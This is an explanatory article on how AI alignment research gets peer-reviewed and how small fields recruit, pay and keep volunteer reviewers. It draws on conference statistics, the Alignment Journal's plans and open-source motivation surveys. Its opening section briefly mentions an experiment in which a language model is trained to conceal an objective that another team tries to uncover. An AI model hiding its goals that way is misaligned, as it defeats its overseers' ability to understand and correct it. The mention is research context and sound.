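# Recruiting and Keeping Volunteer Expert Reviewers in AI Alignment Research

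## What does expert review do, and why is it scarce in a small field?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Some of it is mathematical, such as proofs about how an idealised agent would reason about its own later choices. Some is experimental, as when one team trains a language model to conceal an objective and another team tries to find out what the objective is. Some consists of conceptual arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. Few people can check any one piece of this work closely, and most of those who review it for a journal or conference are unpaid.

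Peer review is the assessment of research by people with expertise comparable to the authors'. *Peer review in context* describes the usual steps. An author sends a manuscript to an editor, who passes it to unpaid reviewers, and they return reports and recommendations. The editor removes the reviewers' names and forwards the reports to the author, who revises and resubmits the paper. This can repeat until the editor accepts or rejects it. Many editors also reject some manuscripts without sending them to reviewers, which is called desk rejection. In computer science, large conferences publish papers much as journals do in other fields. They follow similar steps, but on a fixed calendar and with thousands of papers at once, and senior volunteers called area chairs do the editor's job.

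The routine use of outside reviewers is fairly recent. Horbach and Halffman (2018), in *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*, note that the *British Medical Journal* used them from 1893, while *Nature* did so only from 1973. The practice spread partly because science grew and split into specialities until editors could no longer judge every submission. This problem is acute in alignment research because a proof, an experiment and a conceptual argument may each need a different reviewer.

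### What people want from a review

For *Purposes of peer review*, Severin and Chataway (2021) ran focus groups with researchers, editors and publishers and identified eight purposes. A field deciding how to use scarce expert time needs only to distinguish between catching errors, improving the work, filtering for readers and certifying for outsiders.

Reviewers catch some errors but miss most of them. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 BMJ reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major methodological errors planted in it. The average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, by which time two of the three groups had taken a short training course. That is a good reason to ask several people to review a paper. If every error were equally easy to see and reviewers worked independently, three of them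 would together find about 64%, or nearly six of the nine. But some errors are more obvious than others, and reviewers tend to spot the same obvious ones, so the true figure is probably lower.

Reviewers miss many mistakes in AI papers that are later published. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on the language model GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 papers from two large machine-learning conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and human readers confirmed 83% of the flags they examined. Most of the flagged mistakes were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one flag for a mistake that could affect how a reader interprets or reuses the results.

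Reviewers also rarely rerun a paper's experiments. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), researchers coded a sample of alignment papers and found no independent verification in any of them. Acceptance therefore shows that a few people read the paper and found it sound, but it is much weaker evidence that the results would replicate.

There is less evidence than one might expect that review improves papers. According to *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (2021), reviewers commented about equally on theory, method and writing, yet manuscripts changed little on the study's quantitative measures. Those measures could easily miss clearer writing. People also disagree about how much improving papers matters as a function of review. In Severin and Chataway's groups, early- and mid-career researchers valued feedback, while senior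 researchers and editors wanted a technical assessment and help with a decision. A long review full of advice may therefore please the author without helping the editor decide what to do with the paper.

Expert review filters papers for readers, who don't have time to read them all. According to *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024), review should, at a realistic minimum, keep out work with obvious flaws, and at its best it also helps people prioritise the rest by novelty and impact.

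Certification serves people who cannot judge the work themselves, such as a hiring committee, a funder or a government office. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) describes review as a "community-issued certificate" that results seem plausible, replicable and honest. According to *Peer review in context*, a publication without peer review mostly counts for nothing in career planning. The certificate's worth depends on which venue issued it, but a correct objection to a proof is just as useful in a blog comment as in a formal report.

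### Who pays and who gains

A public good is something everyone can use whether or not they helped produce it, and people tend to produce too little of it. Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, treat reviewing as a classic case, because the reviewer does the work of writing a careful, prompt report while the authors and society benefit.

Suppose, for illustration, that a review takes five hours and saves each of 60 later readers 20 minutes on a flawed argument. The field saves 20 hours in total, but the reviewer, as one of those readers, gets back only 20 minutes. Everyone benefits if the review is written, but each person is better off leaving it to someone else. In practice, 88% of reviewers in software engineering spend more than two hours on a single journal paper, and some people write over 20 reviews a year for conferences alone, according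 to *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026).

People review anyway, so they must have reasons that this sum leaves out. Their motives can be intrinsic, meaning they come from the activity itself, such as interest, enjoyment or a sense of duty, or extrinsic, meaning they come from a separate reward, such as money, reputation or career advantage. Participants interviewed for *Motivations and barriers to engaging in peer review* described both kinds. They spoke of responsibility to science and of learning, but also of benefits to their careers. One said, "Others review my work, so I feel committed to reviewing theirs." But an economist quoted by Chetty and colleagues declined an "invitation" to "work for free". Extrinsic motives are weaker when a journal hides reviewers' names, because an excellent report then earns its writer credit with only one editor.

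### The arithmetic of load

How much a field asks of its reviewers depends on three numbers:

load per reviewer = (papers × reviews per paper) ÷ reviewers

A hypothetical field with 200 submissions a year, three reviews per paper and 100 reviewers needs 600 reviews a year, or six from each reviewer. If each review takes five hours, that is 30 hours a year, most of a working week. If submissions double to 400 and nothing else changes, each reviewer has to write 12. To keep the load at six, the field has to find another 100 reviewers or accept an average of 1.5 reviews per paper.

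Editors must also ask more people than they need, because some decline and others agree and never deliver. The acceptance rate is the share of invitations that people agree to, and the completion rate is the share of agreed reviews that they deliver. Then:

invitations per finished review = 1 ÷ (acceptance rate × completion rate)

Chetty and colleagues found that 66.2% of the reviewers invited by the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2010 and 2011 agreed to review, and 93.7% of those who agreed sent a report before the editor decided. Editors therefore needed about 1.6 invitations per review. At those rates, editors in the invented field send about 970 invitations a year, or roughly ten to each reviewer, and about 1,930 after submissions double.

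That assumes people keep agreeing at the same rate when they get more requests, which seems optimistic. If the rate halves, the editors need about 3,870 invitations, nearly 39 per reviewer, so doubling the papers has quadrupled the requests. And if each person will only do a fixed number of reviews a year, extra invitations only lead to more refusals.

Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, more than doubled from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), submissions rose 68% in one year, from 11,603 to 19,525, while the number of reviewers rose 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674, according to ICLR's fact sheet (2026). A separate ICLR retrospective (2026) counted 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, an average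 of 4.2 each.

A load of 4.2 may be worse than it sounds, because the formula treats all reviews as equal. It leaves out match quality, meaning how closely a task fits the expertise of the person asked to do it. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) examines several years of ICLR's public records and finds that the conference has kept the number of reviews per paper near four since 2021, but that after 2022 the reviews got shorter and reviewers reported less confidence in them. Other things changed at ICLR in the same years, so growth may not be the cause. Still, shorter and less confident reviews are what one would expect if a conference kept up its numbers by asking people who were further from the subject or had less time.

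### How small is the field?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed recent headcount, estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work in technical AI safety across 67 active organisations, with another 500 or so in policy, governance and advocacy. These counts cover AI safety, which is broader than alignment. The author used team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, and calls the final figures intuitive guesses. They are probably too low. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising and suggested an undercount of 50% to 100%. The author estimates that technical staff grow by 21% a year, which would bring 600 to about 730 in 2026.

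The number of AI safety papers has grown much faster than the workforce. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and counted 34 on AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4% of all papers accepted that year. That is a 38-fold increase in five years, while a workforce growing 21% a year would grow 2.6-fold. Silva and Oduro's definition includes security and misuse as well as alignment, so the two counts do not cover quite the same people, but a gap that wide suggests that many of the new authors work outside the specialist organisations.

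The same probably goes for the reviewers. If about a third of submissions are accepted, as at ICLR in 2025, then 1,282 accepted papers imply about 4,000 submissions and, at four reviews each, 16,000 reviews. Split among 600 specialists, that would be more than 26 reviews each per year. Few people could do that many alongside a job, so general machine-learning researchers must be writing many of them. That may be fine for an experiment on a language model, but when a paper starts from problems particular to alignment, the reviewer may be new to the question.

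Individual specialities have very few researchers. The headcount lists three active organisations under agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason, with a total of eight full-time equivalents. Academics and independent researchers add to that number, but probably not by hundreds.

### When authors and reviewers are the same people

A small pool shrinks further when editors exclude people with a conflict of interest, usually anyone who works with an author or has recently written a paper with one. In the invented field, suppose that 15 of the 100 reviewers know a paper's topic. Four of them wrote the paper, and six more are colleagues or recent co-authors of those four, which leaves five. At 1.6 invitations per finished review, three reviews take about five invitations, so the editor has to invite all five and has nobody left for the next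 paper on the topic.

The editor can relax the conflict rules or ask people who know less about the subject, though neither option is comfortable. Large conferences have trouble with partiality even with thousands of reviewers to choose from. NeurIPS mentions in its 2026 handbook that a small number of reviewers have used deceptive bidding, or dishonest requests for particular papers. In a speciality of 15 people, friends and rivals will be assigned each other's papers even without deceptive bidding.

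Anonymity is also weak. Under single-blind review, authors don't know who the reviewers are. Under double-blind review, reviewers don't know who the authors are either. Horbach and Halffman report a common criticism, that a simple web search often reveals who wrote a "blinded" manuscript. Reviewers also reveal themselves through the objections they always raise or the papers they want cited. In November 2025, a software flaw exposed names at a large conference, after which ICLR (2025) reverted reviews and reassigned area chairs. In a small field, an author can often guess who the reviewer is without a leak. This matters most to junior reviewers, who may fear reprisal from a senior author and soften a negative report or decline to write one.

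Reviewing also takes time from the same people who do the research, so a burst of new papers raises demand for reviews just when potential reviewers are busy finishing their own papers. Conferences try to use this overlap by asking for a reviewer from among each submission's authors, but about a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions provided none, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026).

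Close colleagues may also share blind spots. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship across 6,442 papers and finds that the AI safety and AI ethics communities are both insular, and that the links between them depend on a handful of people. An editor in one community who wants a reviewer from the other therefore has few people to ask for an introduction.

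One advantage of a small field is that people expect to meet again, so they notice who does their share of reviewing. An editor who knows a reviewer personally can also explain why a particular paper needs their review. Little of this is possible at a conference with 18,000 reviewers.

### Where alignment work appears

The review a paper gets depends heavily on where its authors submit it. Review is most deliberate at traditional journals, where an editor chooses reviewers for each paper and can look anywhere for them. Authors and reviewers may go through several rounds, and universities respect the result. But the process can take many months, and an editor in mathematics or philosophy may not know whom to ask about alignment. Few journals are dedicated to alignment, and the Alignment Journal began inviting submissions only in 2026.

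Machine-learning conferences announce decisions on a fixed date and carry great weight within computer science. They assign papers under time pressure to reviewers who are mostly authors themselves, and their format suits an experiment with clear results better than a long conceptual argument. Some, including ICLR, publish the reviews, so readers can see the objections.

Workshops are smaller meetings, often held alongside a conference. Their review is usually lighter, with reviewers mainly checking that the work is relevant and competent, and authors can often publish a fuller version elsewhere afterwards. This makes workshops useful for early feedback, but acceptance is only weak evidence of a paper's quality.

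Preprint servers make a manuscript public after basic screening, without expert review. On research forums anyone can comment within hours, and a few posts get closer scrutiny than a conference would give them. But the attention goes mostly to work that is already popular, and a university hiring committee is unlikely to count it.

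## How has the alignment field tried to get its work reviewed?

For most of its history, the field relied on comments for review. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, and from two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Anyone can join LessWrong, a discussion forum, but only approved members can post on the Alignment Forum. No one was responsible for finding qualified readers, so whether an expert read a difficult post depended largely on luck.

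In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to fill this gap by reviewing Alignment Forum posts in depth. They asked readers to suggest posts and explain why each deserved a review. They also hoped to learn what a good review of alignment work looks like, since the field had no conventions for one. The posts they reviewed included Daniel Kokotajlo's thought experiment about what researchers could do with a trillion times more computing power, and Abram Demski's research agenda on teaching machines to follow norms. The series stayed small. Three people can't have the expertise to review everything on a forum, and the project had no editor to recruit others.

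LessWrong runs a larger and longer-lived scheme, the annual LessWrong Review, in which users nominate older posts, review them and vote on them. In some years the site's staff have paid prizes for good reviews. According to a notice attached to *Announcing ILIAD Theoretical AI Alignment Conference*, the Review is meant to find the posts that have best stood the test of time, and the top fifty or so get a prominent place on the site. The stated hope is that the Review judges lasting value better than karma, the score a post earns from readers' votes. The ILIAD announcement was posted in 2024 but became eligible for the Review only at the end of 2025.

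A delay of a year or more suits a prize, because by then readers know whether an idea proved useful, but it is much less helpful to an author who wants to fix a mistake before other people build on it. Participants also choose what to read, so a technical post that few of them can follow may never get an expert review.

### Is in-depth review worth an expert's time?

People in the field disagree about how much time formal review deserves. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), a progress report by the organisers of an alignment conference, lists the complaints on each side. Some alignment researchers think academia is too slow, too attached to credentials and unwilling to criticise misleading work in public. Some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy, reinvent old ideas and ignore the strongest objections to their own. The organisers thought many of these criticisms had a good deal of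 truth but that people often aimed them at the wrong targets.

Critics of formal review mostly object that it takes reviewers away from other work. Forum commenters already wanted to discuss the post, whereas an assigned reviewer may spend several hours on a paper that holds little interest for them, and those hours are largely wasted if the paper is weak. The organisers agree that researchers' time is the scarce resource, but argue that review usually uses it badly by sending papers to the wrong people and then reducing everything the reviewers learned to a single verdict. They also think it is easy to overlook the burden forums place on authors, who spend time answering poor comments and feel some pressure to write for non-experts.

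The same group later founded the Alignment Journal, and Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues set out its planned policies in *An Alignment Journal* in April 2026. They suggested that the share of working hours researchers spend on review should vary widely, from none to a quarter. They thought full-time reviewing would be bad because the reviewer would no longer be doing research.

They also argued that paying for review adds little to the cost of research. A typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries, so spending $3,000 on reviewing it adds only 1.5% to 6%. This argument is persuasive if the field lacks money. It is less persuasive in a speciality as small as agent foundations, because a larger budget doesn't by itself add people who can check a proof. But the field can use the money to persuade a mathematician or an economist from outside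 to learn enough to help.

Some alignment work may also be too unfinished for review to do much good. When MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced their journal on the forums in *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon*, one commenter replied that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical, and asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy that was not yet clear even to its author. A member of the team asked in return whether such work would benefit from review, whether reviewers could improve it, and whether other researchers could learn anything credible from its publication. The team member admitted that a new technical journal takes a risk when it publishes in fields with less objective standards, since even a slight appearance of softness could damage it early on, but also said there was no point in founding a journal that shut out the work that mattered.

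### Two rounds of conference proceedings

ILIAD, a conference on mathematical and theoretical alignment research, brought about 120 people to Berkeley in August 2024. Its organisers first tried formal review on a small scale. Several people warned them that publishing proceedings would be an enormous amount of work. The organisers went ahead, partly because fields such as game theory and cybernetics had benefited from a first conference followed by a journal.

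According to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, the first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months. The organisers called this silly and said that two months should be the maximum. They had worried most about getting too few submissions, but they got enough and were happy with the overall quality. Reviewing was the weak point. The organisers assigned each submitting author two papers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise, and it was hard to hold every paper to the same standard.

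Random assignment solves the recruitment problem, since everyone who submits must write two reviews and nobody has to send invitations. But it doesn't match papers to reviewers' expertise. A decision theorist who receives a paper on the statistics of neural networks can comment on the writing and perhaps the logic, but probably can't say whether the main result is new.

For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organisers planned to post submissions publicly while they were under review and to let anyone send the editor an unsolicited report. They also offered reviewers $200 for a useful review or $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for writing the reviewer abstract, a short public assessment that appears with an accepted paper. The editor judged quality, and positive and negative reviews earned the same. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at $300 each, plus one abstract,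 the cost came to about $850 per paper.

The $300 average is a little odd because it implies that half of the reviews earned the higher rate, which the organisers had originally reserved for unusually excellent work. Perhaps the reviewers were very good, or perhaps the editors, who may know many of them personally, found it awkward to tell a colleague that their review was only useful. The figure may also be partly an estimate, because the organisers had not yet sent any payments when they reported it in April 2026.

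First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond to authors after the conference. The organisers wondered whether they should tie payment to the whole exchange instead of the first report. They also recognised that the conference date could explain the difference, since it gave reviewers a deadline for their reports but not for their later replies. Reviewers earned no bonus for speed. ODYSSEY shows that an alignment venue can run a paid system without obvious trouble, but it doesn't show how much the money helped, because it had no unpaid comparison group and didn't survey its reviewers.

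### What kind of journal?

The founders considered a larger conference, with its fixed deadlines and ready supply of reviewers, but decided against it. They wanted to publish continuously and to use reviewers from neighbouring disciplines who would never submit to an alignment conference. They also thought that artificial deadlines encourage careless reviews. They hoped to make up for the speed lost without deadlines by paying reviewers to finish early and giving authors periodic awards to aim for.

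The journal is a philanthropic project under Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that also runs a research fellowship. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added some support, and NTT Research contributed in kind. The founders expect to turn the journal into an independent nonprofit later.

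According to the Alignment Journal, its eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, Andrew Saxe, who studies neuroscience and machine learning at University College London, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe agents. A senior editor can handle a paper personally but usually recruits an action editor, who finds the reviewers and leads the discussion, much like an area chair at a conference. Seven advisers, among them Paul Christiano, Scott Aaronson and Marcus Hutter, advise on strategy and don't normally handle papers. An adviser may also agree to serve as ombudsman and hear complaints about the editors. Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run operations.

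In the April plan, reviewers are paid but the action editors who handle papers are not. This may become a bottleneck, because an action editor's work is at least as hard to replace as a reviewer's. The editor has to understand the paper well enough to know whom to ask, persuade those people to review it, chase late reports, keep the argument civil and decide which reviews deserve extra money. If the journal succeeds in attracting papers, it will need many more editors willing to do this work unpaid.

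The journal has a narrow scope. Its editors look for papers whose main claim would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Theorems qualify, as do conceptual arguments precise enough to be proved wrong. Experiments are welcome when they test such a claim, and the editors want more negative results, such as counterexamples to claimed safety guarantees. They turn away most benchmark papers, papers on new training techniques judged mainly by performance, and interpretability papers that report findings about a model's internals without a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

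These rules affect the supply of reviewers as well as papers. They exclude much of the work that general machine-learning researchers could review, leaving much that only a few specialists can. But the journal also lists subjects it would like to connect to alignment, including causal inference, statistical physics, social choice theory and moral philosophy, and each of these has many experts who have never reviewed an alignment paper. For example, someone who studies voting rules can check a theorem about combining several people's preferences. If they don't see why the theorem matters to alignment researchers, an editor who knows both fields can explain.

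### How reviewers and papers find each other

The most unusual part of the recruiting plan is that any researcher can volunteer to review a paper or suggest someone else. The journal publicly lists each paper that passes an editor's initial check, and the editor assesses volunteers' expertise the same way as any other candidate's. Authors can also propose reviewers, but the editor will typically invite at most one of the people they propose. The founders have also been testing language models that suggest reviewers.

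SciPost Physics, a successful newer journal, already lists papers under review and invites any researcher to send a report. Open invitations help an editor find people who are interested in a paper, which the editor can't tell from a list of their publications. Someone who asks to review a paper has presumably read the abstract and wants to think about it. They may also be the author's friend or rival, so the editor has to check. The founders argue that the resulting bias is probably much smaller than the bias in reviewers whom authors suggest.

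If a publicly listed paper is never published, readers can also infer that the editors rejected it or the authors withdrew it. This may put off people from fields where rejections stay private. The founders have had feedback for and against listing papers, and say that most of it was in favour.

Editors still have to protect reviewers from bad submissions, which language models have made very easy to write. One commenter on the first announcement suggested that authors stake money and lose it if reviewers judged their paper worthless. The team liked the idea but expected it to alarm universities. They pointed to *Quantum*, a physics journal that charges modest fees and waives them for anyone who asks. As far as they knew, its editors had kept poor papers away from reviewers simply by rejecting them early. The Alignment Journal plans to do the same for now.

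Reviewing will be semi-confidential. Reviewers know who the authors are, since the journal requires a public preprint that would reveal their names anyway. Authors don't know who the reviewers are during the review, and the discussion stays private. If the editors accept the paper, they publish the reviewers' names by default, but can grant permanent anonymity in unusual cases. If they reject it, the names stay hidden, but the authors may publish the discussion, for instance if they think the reviews were unfair. Reviewers may also adapt their own comments and post them publicly.

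This arrangement protects reviewers who recommend rejection, who are the most likely to face reprisal. The founders acknowledge that a reviewer can still unfairly get a good paper rejected and never be identified. Reviewers also get public credit only if the paper is accepted, so almost nobody will know if one spends ten hours finding a fatal error in a proof, even though that is a great service to the field.

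The founders want authors and reviewers to talk informally, as they would in a private forum. A reviewer can ask a clarifying question before writing a full report, which could prevent hours of work based on a misunderstanding. The editor closes the conversation when it stops being useful. This format may help with the slow follow-up at ODYSSEY, although long informal discussions can also take more of a reviewer's time than two formal letters would.

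### The reviewer abstract

In most journals, readers learn only that reviewers approved a paper. They learn much more from conferences that publish their reviews, but they have to work through a long argument in which later replies may have settled early objections. A reviewer abstract is meant to give readers the useful part of that discussion. At the end of the review process, the editor asks one reviewer to describe what the paper does, how it relates to earlier work, its weaknesses and who would benefit from reading it. That reviewer can borrow text from anyone in the discussion.

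ODYSSEY's instructions suggested 150 to 500 words and told reviewers to avoid overall verdicts. A reviewer who thought an argument was weak had to describe the fault so that readers could judge its importance themselves. In an abstract for a decision theory paper by Abram Demski, for example, Daniel Herrmann explained the paper's two contributions, then warned that the theorems depend on strong assumptions, the formalism is dense, and people looking for surprising mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. Herrmann still recommended a careful reading to anyone interested in how to evaluate decision theories. An author would be unlikely to include any of these warnings in their own abstract.

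In another, Rif A. Saurous reviewed a mathematical model in which general abilities appear abruptly once an AI system passes a certain size. Saurous pointed out that the paper does not explain why this happens, and that nobody yet knows which values of the model's parameters are realistic. These caveats help readers from other fields, who might otherwise take the model's curve as a forecast.

Authors don't have to endorse the reviewer's abstract, and they can withdraw the paper if they object to a passage and can't persuade the reviewer or the editor to change it. The organisers expected conflict over this at ODYSSEY but saw very little. The abstracts may have been fair, or reviewers may have softened them in advance, particularly if they intended to sign. The three published examples contain plenty of criticism, which is somewhat reassuring, but the organisers picked them to show the format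 at its best.

The founders also considered asking editors to write these abstracts. An editor might summarise the whole discussion more neutrally, whereas a reviewer may repeat their first report. The founders chose reviewers because they have studied the paper more closely, and to avoid giving unpaid editors more work.

### What a review would pay

The April plan proposed to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and offered one possible schedule. The base rate was $100 plus $20 per page, not counting appendices, and the editor would double it for an excellent review. A reviewer would earn another $100 for each week before a nominal four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. In symbols:

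payment = q × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for the abstract

Here q is 1 for a standard review and 2 for an excellent one, and the last term applies only to the person who writes the abstract.

For a 20-page paper the base is $100 + $400 = $500. A standard review that arrives within three weeks is one week early, so it earns $600. An excellent review within two weeks earns $1,000 for the doubled base and $200 for speed, and if its writer also produces the abstract, the total is $1,500. Applying the same formula to other lengths gives:

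| Length of paper | Standard review, on time | Excellent review, on time | Excellent, two weeks early, with abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages | $300 | $600 | $1,100 |
| 20 pages | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| 40 pages | $900 | $1,800 | $2,300 |

The payment schedule mostly rewards care over speed. On a 20-page paper, an excellent review adds $500 and each early week adds only $100, so a reviewer who needs the full month to do the job properly should take it. But on a five-page paper, an excellent review adds only $200, the same as finishing two weeks early. The journal might get hasty reviews of its shortest papers, even though short papers in mathematics can be the hardest to check.

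Paying by the page has a similar problem, because a dense ten-page proof can take longer to review than a 40-page essay. The founders reason that reviewing work grows roughly with length, and they don't mind if page rates make editors hesitate over long papers with small results. But if a standard review of a 20-page paper takes five hours and pays $600, the reviewer earns $120 an hour, while a ten-page proof that takes 15 hours and pays $300 works out to $20 an hour. The plan mentions that difficulty might affect the amount, but the sample schedule is based only on page count.

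The $300 for writing the reviewer abstract also gives reviewers a small incentive to recommend acceptance, because only accepted papers have one. If three reviewers are equally likely to write it, acceptance is worth an average of $100 to each. Few experts would recommend a bad paper for that amount, but the journal could easily offset the incentive by paying a similar bonus for the most useful report on a rejected paper.

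The founders listed several risks. Reviewers may dispute an editor's judgement of quality, or suspect that favourable reviews earn more. Editors may be generous to friends. Academics elsewhere may see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Payment might also weaken the goodwill that makes people review for free. The founders said they would change or scrap the scheme if it did harm.

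Most reviewers who work for government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US national laboratories, can't accept payment, and neither can foreign graduate students on education visas. The journal intends to let reviewers send their payment to a charity instead, though the founders expect this to be a much weaker incentive. Travel funding doesn't solve the problem, because US tax and visa rules generally treat it as pay when it depends on work. These exclusions matter in such a small field, because government institutes employ some of the people best able to review safety research and graduate students often have the most time.

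At the founders' figure of about $3,000 per paper, a journal that sent 50 papers a year to reviewers would pay them $150,000, and one that sent 200 would pay $600,000. Authors pay no fees, so donors have to provide this money each year. Editors can limit the cost by rejecting some papers before they reach reviewers.

### The journal opens

The team first said that submissions would open no earlier than April 2026 and that it eventually aimed to publish papers about a month after receiving them. It began by inviting selected authors to submit. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit. They now call the reviewer abstract a "review summary".

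On the same day, the Alignment Journal's homepage confirmed that the journal pays reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, but gave no amounts. The April schedule was explicitly a starting point, so prospective reviewers should ask for the current terms.

The homepage also listed four papers under review, with three of their nine reviewer places filled. A survey of the limitations of methods for controlling superintelligent AI had two of the three reviewers it needed. A paper proving that capable agents must contain a model of their surroundings had one of two. The other two papers, one on safe decisions by panels of misaligned AI reviewers and one on AI systems that optimise an imperfect version of human values, each needed two and had none.

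This count is weak evidence because it comes from the day the journal opened to everyone, and the homepage did not show how long each paper had been waiting. At the economics journal's rate of about 1.6 invitations per finished review, filling the remaining six places would take about ten invitations, which is easy for four papers. With two or three reviewers each, 100 papers would need roughly 320 to 480 invitations, many of them to the same people unless self-nomination brings in new reviewers.

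The founders promised in *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon* to publish turnaround times, reviewer load and author satisfaction, and to continue the journal only if the community's feedback was positive. The data would be more useful to other small fields if the founders also reported how many invitations people declined and whether self-nominated volunteers wrote better reviews than those an editor had approached.

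### Paid evaluation without a journal

The Unjournal commissions experts to evaluate research that is already public, then publishes their reports and ratings alongside the author's response. Authors can still submit the same work to a journal. The Unjournal concentrates on economics, quantitative social science and research relevant to policy, and its *Research candidates for evaluation* page includes AI governance among its subjects. David Reinstein, who works on the Unjournal, has also helped plan the Alignment Journal.

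This arrangement lets evaluators choose important work without waiting for anyone to submit it. In The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (2026), for example, the team considered whether to evaluate an essay that the philosopher Toby Ord had posted online in October 2025 about how well reinforcement learning improves with more computing power. However, authors who never asked for an evaluation have less reason to revise in response to it, and a hiring committee may not know how to interpret the ratings. The team also considered whether The Unjournal should move further into technical AI safety without duplicating the Alignment Journal. If it does, both will send requests to many of the same experts.

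## Why do people work unpaid on Wikipedia and open-source software?

The alignment field's review schemes are too new and too small to show why people take part or keep going. Wikipedia and open-source software have a much longer record and, like peer review, are public goods. Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and change, and volunteers have written a great deal of it. Researchers have asked contributors about their motives since around 2000, and a few have observed how contributors respond when their circumstances change.

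### What contributors say

For *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (2005), Lakhani and Wolf surveyed 684 developers from 287 projects on SourceForge, an open-source hosting site, in October 2001 and April 2002. Each developer picked up to three reasons for working on a particular project. Nearly 59% needed the software themselves, for work or other purposes. About 45% found writing the code intellectually stimulating, and 41% wanted to improve their programming. A third believed that code should be open, and 29% felt they owed something in return for the open-source software they used. Only 11% wanted a better reputation among other open-source programmers.

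For their 2001 conference paper *Working for Free?*, Hars and Ou emailed 389 people from open-source discussion lists and analysed 79 replies. Of these respondents, 88% scored high on wanting to build their skills and 80% on enjoying the work and feeling competent at it. Only 17% scored high on altruism, but that figure is hard to interpret because one of the altruism questions asked whether people agreed that "Recognition from others is my greatest reward", which many altruists would deny.

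Wikipedia's editors rate enjoyment as their strongest motive, followed by ideals. *What Motivates Wikipedians?* (Nov, 2007) reports 151 valid responses from a random sample of 370 people on a public list of English Wikipedia editors. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated fun at 6.10 on average, ideology (such as the belief that information should be free) at 5.59, and career benefits at 1.67.

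Enjoyment ranks high in all three surveys, but the results for reputation are less consistent. In Hars and Ou's sample, 43% scored high on wanting recognition from peers, about four times the share who chose reputation in Lakhani and Wolf's. Much of this difference may come from the survey format, because Lakhani and Wolf's respondents could give only three reasons and would have left out minor ones.

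### Joining and staying

In June and July 2020, Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues asked 242 open-source contributors many of the older questions (*The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, 2021). They also asked contributors to explain in their own words why they had started contributing and why they continued. People could give several reasons.

| Reason | For starting | For continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Needing the software | 29.0% | 21.7% |
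| Learning | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Altruism | 18.0% | 26.7% |
| Ideology | 12.9% | 8.8% |
| Giving something back | 12.9% | 18.0% |
| Pay | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Fun | 9.2% | 18.9% |
| Reputation | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| Attachment to the community | 3.2% | 8.8% |

People most often started because they needed the software, but altruism and learning were more common reasons for continuing. Fun was cited twice as often for continuing as for starting. Some of the increases occurred only because people gave more reasons for continuing (347) than for starting (281). As a share of all reasons given, fun still rose from 7% to 12%, while learning fell from 16% to 14% and pay barely changed.

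The respondents had an average of nine years' experience, so many were recalling a decision from long ago. They were also people who had stayed, since someone who fixed one annoying bug and left would probably not have answered. The table therefore shows how committed contributors remember their reasons changing, and a project can't use it to predict which newcomers will stay.

People who had contributed for at least 15 years were more likely than those with three years or less to mention altruism or pay as reasons for continuing, while the newer contributors were more likely to mention their careers, learning or fun. If researchers are similar, a doctoral student and a professor may review for different reasons.

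### How many are really volunteers?

Many open-source contributors earn a salary while they do the work. In Lakhani and Wolf's survey, 87% said they received no direct payment for the project. But 38% worked on it during office hours with their supervisor's knowledge, and another 17% did so without their supervisor knowing. Lakhani and Wolf counted contributors as paid if they received direct payment or their supervisor knew about the work, which came to about 40% of the sample.

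These paid contributors spent an average of 17.7 hours a week on open-source projects, compared with 11.7 for volunteers, so the 40% supplied about half of all the hours. Hars and Ou counted only people paid directly for open-source work and found a bigger imbalance. These people made up 16% of their respondents but contributed 38% of the hours.

In Gerosa and colleagues' later sample, 61% were unpaid, 12% were mostly unpaid, and the other 27% ranged from an even mix of paid and unpaid work to full pay. The paid share was substantial in each of these samples, but none of them represents all open-source programmers, so they can't show whether that share has grown.

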